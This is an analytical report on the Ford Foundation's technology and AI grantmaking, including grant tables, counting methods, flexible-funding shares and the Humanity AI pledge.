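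A Ford spokesperson told Devex in December 2025 that more than 80% of Ford's grants were now flexible and multiyear, a much higher figure. Ford and CEP both included core support, so the difference isn't due to definitions. Ford may have been counting dollars, which would give more weight to large BUILD grants, while CEP counted grantees. The surveys also covered grants active in 2023 or earlier. Even so, a rise from 42% to 80% in two years would be remarkable, and Ford did not publish its calculation.

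Project grants also varied in how restrictive they were. Since January 2023, Ford has paid at least an extra 25% of a project's direct costs on qualifying grants, toward overheads such as rent and accounting. In the 2024 survey, 56% of grantees with project support reported that the grant covered at least the full cost of the work, while 38% reported a shortfall that they had to make up with money from elsewhere.

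### Where the money went

Most of the program's money stayed in the United States. Of the $126.2 million it approved in 2022 and 2023, 9% was international. In 2023 alone, the program's international share was 13%, compared with 25% across all the programs in Ford's 2023 summary.

The technology share can swing widely because it depends on very few grants. The program made 13 international grants in 2022 and 7 in 2023, but the total doubled because the average grant rose from $284,000 to $1.06 million. The 2023 total of $7.4 million is close to the $7 million marked international in the 2021 fact sheet, and the 2022 total is about half that.

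Ford doesn't explain in its summaries what makes a grant "international". The term could mean that an office abroad made the grant, that the grantee is foreign or that the work takes place in another country. The individual records are little help, since those for nine of the eleven grants above list only the United States as the benefiting location. The location is unknown for the other two, The Markup's grant and the largest one to the university fund.

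Ford said that about 52% of the money in BUILD's first round went to organizations focused on the global south, a loose term for the poorer countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East. Si, in an outside count using Ford's database, found only 23.8%, or $212.8 million. That count covers all of Ford's programs and has no separate figure for technology.

Si counted only grants whose benefiting location included a country in the global south and left out those Ford had tagged "Worldwide". To close the gap on their own, the worldwide grants would have to make up about 28% of the first round, or roughly $250 million. That is possible, since 19 of the 43 earlier internet grants had the worldwide tag. But a worldwide grant may also pay for work in Europe or the United States, so counting all of that money toward the global south would be as misleading as counting none of it.

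Neither percentage measures how much money went to organizations based in the global south. The Fund for Global Human Rights, which received $13.2 million from BUILD, works mostly there but is based in the United States. Among recipients based in the global south, Si's largest was CIVICUS, a South Africa-based alliance of civil society groups, with $10.9 million.

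## AI grants, and technology giving since 2024

The Ford Foundation's earliest known AI grant, approved in October 2017, was $250,000 to New York University. It paid for a new post at the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, to guide research on AI and civil rights. By the end of 2025, Ford had approved at least 21 AI-related grants, worth $9.9 million in all. The total depends on what counts as an AI grant, because Ford's database has no field for the subject.

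### Three ways to count AI giving

The narrowest count includes only grants whose purpose text mentions AI. This rule is easy to check and includes AI work at organizations that mostly do other things. In July 2024, for example, the Ford Foundation approved $120,000 for the University of Ghana for its journal *Feminist Africa* to bring scholars together to share research on feminism and AI in Africa.

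But this count depends on how Ford words its grants. Ford has made three grants to the Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (DAIR), which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded in 2021 to study AI's effects on marginalized groups. The purpose text of the largest, $1.25 million in April 2025, is just "General Support", so a search for AI misses it. This method will miss more AI money if Ford gives more general support.

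Counting every grant to organizations that work mainly on AI solves that problem. This count includes the DAIR grant and the $367,500 that the Ford Foundation approved for AI Now in November 2025 to study "unaccountable and concentrated power within the tech industry". However, it leaves out the University of Ghana, and someone has to decide which organizations qualify. AI for the People is a doubtful case because, despite its name, the Ford Foundation gave it $300,000 in 2021 for work against disinformation aimed at Black communities and other communities of color.

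The widest count covers the whole Technology and Society program. It is the only one of the three counts for which Ford has published totals, but much of the money pays for work other than AI, such as university courses and broadband policy. The count may also miss some AI grants. Ford made five grants to Partnership on AI, a forum where companies, academics, journalists and civil society groups work together. It tagged four of them "Fair economies" rather than "Technology", so another program may have paid for those four.

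| Count | Grants | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose text names AI | 18 | $8.0 million |
| All grants to organizations that work mainly on AI | 20 | $9.8 million |
| Grants that meet either test | 21 | $9.9 million |
| Whole technology program, 2023 only | 116 | $56.8 million |

The AI grants that Ford approved in 2023 come to $3.3 million, or about 6% of the program's total for that year.

### The known AI grants

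Several of these organizations received their Ford money through another nonprofit or a university, named in brackets in the table. If Ford later increased a grant, the table lists both years.

| Organization | Year | Amount | Support | Benefiting location | Purpose names AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Now (New York University) | 2017 | $250,000 | Project | United States, Worldwide | Yes |
| AI Now (New York University) | 2019 | $250,000 | Core | United States, Worldwide | Yes |
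| AI Now (Aspiration) | 2023, 2024 | $575,000 | Core | Unknown | Only in "AI Now" |
| AI Now (Aspiration) | 2025 | $0 | Core | Europe, United States, Worldwide | Only in "AI Now" |
| AI Now | 2025 | $367,500 | General | Europe, United States | No |
| Algorithmic Justice League (YarnLabs) | 2020 | $121,330 | Core | United States | Yes |
| Algorithmic Justice League (New Venture Fund) | 2020 | $78,670 | Core | United States | Yes |
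| Algorithmic Justice League (New Venture Fund) | 2021 | $570,000 | Core | United States | Yes |
| Algorithmic Justice League (Code for Science and Society) | 2023 | $1,330,000 | Core | United States | Yes |
| Algorithmic Justice League (Allied Media Projects) | 2025 | $710,144 | Core | Unknown | Yes |
| DAIR (Code for Science and Society) | 2021 | $1,000,000 | Core | Africa, United States, Worldwide | Yes |
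| DAIR (Code for Science and Society) | 2023 | $1,100,000 | Core | Unknown | Yes |
| DAIR | 2025 | $1,250,000 | General | Unknown | No |
| Partnership on AI | 2020 | $200,000 | Project | United States, Worldwide | Yes |
| Partnership on AI | 2022 | $250,000 | Project | Unknown | Yes |
| Partnership on AI | 2023, 2025 | $550,000 | Core | United States | Yes |
| Partnership on AI | 2024 | $250,000 | Project | Unknown | Yes |
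| Partnership on AI | 2025 | $100,000 | Core | Unknown | Yes |
| Black in AI | 2021, 2023 | $450,000 | General | Worldwide | Yes |
| Black in AI | 2024 | $100,000 | General | United States, Worldwide | Yes |
| AI for the People | 2021 | $300,000 | General | United States | No |
| University of Ghana | 2024 | $120,000 | Project | Unknown | Yes |

DAIR received the most, $3.35 million, followed by the Algorithmic Justice League with $2.8 million. The league, led by the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini, uses research and art to draw attention to bias in AI. AI Now received $1.4 million and Partnership on AI just under that.

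In a ranking by the grantee named in Ford's database, Code for Science and Society would come first with $3.43 million, which includes money for both DAIR and the league. The league would not appear.

These totals are lower bounds. They leave out organizations such as Data & Society, which does some AI work and whose latest Ford record lists $0, and the Disability x Tech Fund, which Ford started through Borealis Philanthropy. The fund supports work to counter bias against disabled people in algorithms and AI, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Seek to Advance A.I. for Good* (2023). Even a complete total might be small compared with what some other funders have given. The Chronicle reported that the Knight Foundation planned to spend $30 million on one ethical technology institute at Georgetown University.

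One entry could make the total too high. In April 2020 the Ford Foundation approved $121,330 for the Algorithmic Justice League through YarnLabs, and that August it approved $78,670 through the New Venture Fund, with the same purpose text. The two amounts add up to exactly $200,000. Ford probably approved $200,000 at first, then moved the unspent part when the league changed hosts and reduced the first record to match.

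A similar transfer may have happened in 2025. In October, the Ford Foundation approved $710,144 for the league through a new host, Allied Media Projects, when the league's existing $1.33 million Ford grant still ran until June 2026. The two grants again have the same purpose text, but this time the older record still shows the full amount. If the $710,144 is a transferred balance, the AI total falls to $9.2 million. But if the league had spent the older grant evenly, it would have had only about $370,000 left by then, so at least some of the $710,144 may be new money.

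A change of host could also explain AI Now's $0 record. In February 2025 the Ford Foundation approved a two-year grant for AI Now through Aspiration, and nine months later it gave AI Now money directly. Ford may have canceled the first grant and replaced it, though there is no reference to the other grant in either record.

### DAIR's starting money

DAIR began with $3.7 million from the MacArthur, Ford, Open Society and Rockefeller foundations and the Kapor Center, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. There is no published breakdown, but Ford's part was probably the $1 million (27% of the total) it approved in October 2021, the year DAIR started. Rockefeller Foundation's *Grants to Black in AI and DAIR* (2022) announced nearly $200,000 for DAIR. If both grants were part of the $3.7 million, the other three funders gave about $2.5 million.

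The Chronicle also reported that the Algorithmic Justice League had received at least $1.9 million from five foundations by July 2023. Ford had approved $770,000 for the league by then, about 40% of that amount.

Ford used its "social bond" to pay for the 2021 DAIR grant and the $570,000 it approved for the league that year. Ford borrowed this money from investors during the COVID-19 pandemic to support nonprofits through the crisis. Its *Awarded grants* page describes the bond as a one-time source of up to $1 billion. The bond provided about three quarters of the known AI money for 2021, so that year's total is a poor guide to Ford's regular AI budget.

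### How much of the AI money was flexible

| Type of support | Grants | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 5 | $2.5 million | 25% |
| Core | 11 | $6.4 million | 64% |
| Project | 5 | $1.1 million | 11% |

Between 25% and 89% of this money was flexible by the rules used for the earlier grants. The range is wide because Ford records support for a hosted group as core support, even when the money is for the group as a whole. For example, Ford gave DAIR core support through Code for Science and Society in 2023, then general support in 2025, when DAIR could receive the money itself. DAIR could probably use both grants in much the same way.

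About 80% of the money is flexible if core support for DAIR, the league and AI Now as a whole is counted along with general support. That count leaves out $250,000 approved in 2019 for one AI Now research program, and core support for two projects at Partnership on AI: $550,000 for a program on openness in AI and $100,000 for a "roadmap" to make AI more accountable.

Partnership on AI also received most of the project money. The Ford Foundation approved $200,000 in 2020 to give workers a say in how AI develops, and its records show two more grants of $250,000 each for the same work, in 2022 and 2024. The three consecutive two-year grants provided six years of support, but Partnership on AI had to spend all of it on one initiative.

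By contrast, Black in AI, which works to bring more Black people into AI research, has received only general support. The Ford Foundation approved $250,000 in 2021 and added $200,000 in 2023. In September 2024 it approved $100,000 for one year, close to the earlier average of $112,500 a year.

### Where the AI money went

Eight of the 21 grants, making up 44% of the money, have an unknown benefiting location. Another 30% of the money was for the United States alone, and 22% for the United States and other places. The remaining 5% was the first grant to Black in AI, which Ford tagged only "Worldwide".

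The University of Ghana is the only grantee in the table based outside the United States, but Ford's offices abroad may have funded AI work by other foreign organizations that the table omits.

### Technology totals for 2024 and 2025

The latest known totals for the Technology and Society program are for 2023. The Ford Foundation's 2025 accounts give only totals for all subjects, including $854.3 million paid. If technology kept its 2022 and 2023 share of approvals, a little over 9%, the program approved roughly $72 million to $75 million a year in 2024 and 2025. This is only a guess, since Ford may have changed the program's budget when it joined a large AI pledge in 2025.

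The known AI grants that Ford approved in those two years, including increases to older grants, total $3.3 million. That is about 2% of the estimate, so this account is missing most of the program's recent grants.

DevelopmentAid counted 3,716 Ford grants for the two years. Seven of the AI grants in the table are new grants from that period, equal to 0.2% of that count. Technology was not among the three most common subjects, which were civil and human rights, arts and media, and civic participation.

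Besides the US office's 70% share, DevelopmentAid counted 403 grants by the South American offices and 400 by those in Africa, excluding North Africa. Such counts are a weak guide to where grantees use the money. For example, Ford listed Africa, the United States and Worldwide as the benefiting locations of its 2021 DAIR grant, but a count by office would put the whole grant in one region.

The count of grants by office seems to understate Ford's work abroad. According to the OECD, which tracks development funding, Ford spent $333.6 million on development in other countries in 2024, 40% of everything it paid out that year. Its offices abroad made only 30% of the grants in DevelopmentAid's count. Those offices may make larger grants than the New York office does, but New York probably also funds a good deal of work abroad.

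Some of the money for work abroad goes to organizations based elsewhere. According to the OECD, civil society groups received $271.9 million of Ford's development funding, and only 48% of that went to groups in developing countries.

In the OECD data, about 78% of Ford's money for civil society groups was core support, which is flexible. That is close to Ford's own claim of more than 80%, and it supports the idea that Ford's figure is a share of dollars, while the much lower figure in the grantee survey is a share of grantees. But the OECD figure covers only work abroad and includes one-year grants.

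### The joint pledges

Ford has joined two group pledges that are much larger than its known AI grants. In November 2023 ten foundations committed more than $200 million in total to reducing the harms of AI, according to Longterm Wiki, a reference site that cites Ford's announcement. Ford's partners were the Packard, Heising-Simons, MacArthur, Kapor, Mozilla and Open Society foundations, Democracy Fund, Omidyar Network and Wallace Global Fund.

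In October 2025 Ford and nine partners announced Humanity AI, a commitment of $500 million over five years to make AI serve the public. Six foundations belong to both groups: Ford, Packard, MacArthur, Kapor, Mozilla and Omidyar. The other four members of Humanity AI are the Doris Duke, Lumina and Mellon foundations and Siegel Family Endowment.

Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors manages a pooled fund that holds part of the Humanity AI money, according to Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500M to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. Klein (2026) wrote in *MacArthur's $500M Humanity AI Bet* that each of the ten funders also keeps making its own grants. MacArthur, for example, has announced $10 million in "aligned" grants, including $2 million for AI Now, according to Granted, a site for grant seekers. The size of the pooled fund is therefore unknown and could be much smaller than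 $500 million.

On 12 May 2026 Humanity AI announced "more than $18 million" in new grants from the pool. The Ford Foundation version of the announcement has the fullest list:

| Part | Amount |
|---|---|
| Ten grants of $500,000 each | $5 million |
| AI Civics, a public education program | $3 million |
| Open call for applications | $10 million |

More than half of the money had no recipient yet. Data & Society leads AI Civics, which will begin with meetings in libraries, run with the Digital Public Library of America. This probably makes Data & Society the largest grantee, but the announcement does not give each organization's share of the $3 million.

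The ten grants of $500,000 went to AI Now, the Center for Democracy and Technology, the Center on Resilience & Digital Justice, the Council on Foreign Relations, DAIR, Kinfolk Tech, Partnership on AI, the Pulitzer Center, Student Defense and TechEquity. The Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) omits the Center on Resilience & Digital Justice, so a total taken from that version would be $500,000 short.

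Humanity AI planned to launch the open call in the summer of 2026. According to an undated listing on Granted, the call will prioritize communities that AI funders have tended to overlook, including those in the South and in rural areas, and detailed criteria are still to come. It is unclear whether the call has opened, and no awards from it are known.

### Why the pledges can't be added to Ford's total

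Ford does not appear to have published its own contribution to either pledge. There is no reason to assume that the Humanity AI partners are contributing equally, which would be $50 million each, or $10 million a year, since Ford is far larger than some of them. The $500 million is a five-year pledge, so it can't be compared with grants that Ford has already approved. It may also include grants that the partners make separately, as the NetGain total did.

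A pooled fund can also make Ford's money harder to trace. If Ford pays into the Humanity AI pool, its database should list the grant under Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors, without showing how much eventually reached AI Now or DAIR. A Ford grant to Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors isn't necessarily for Humanity AI, because the organization manages money for many other causes. DevelopmentAid found a $15 million Ford grant to the organization, but nothing links it to Humanity AI.

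The same money can be counted twice, as with Ford's grants to the university fund. If Ford put $5 million into the pool and the pool used it for ten grants of $500,000, adding Ford's payment to those grants would give $10 million. Adding the two pledges to get $700 million carries a similar risk, because the six foundations that joined both may have counted some of the same grants toward each.
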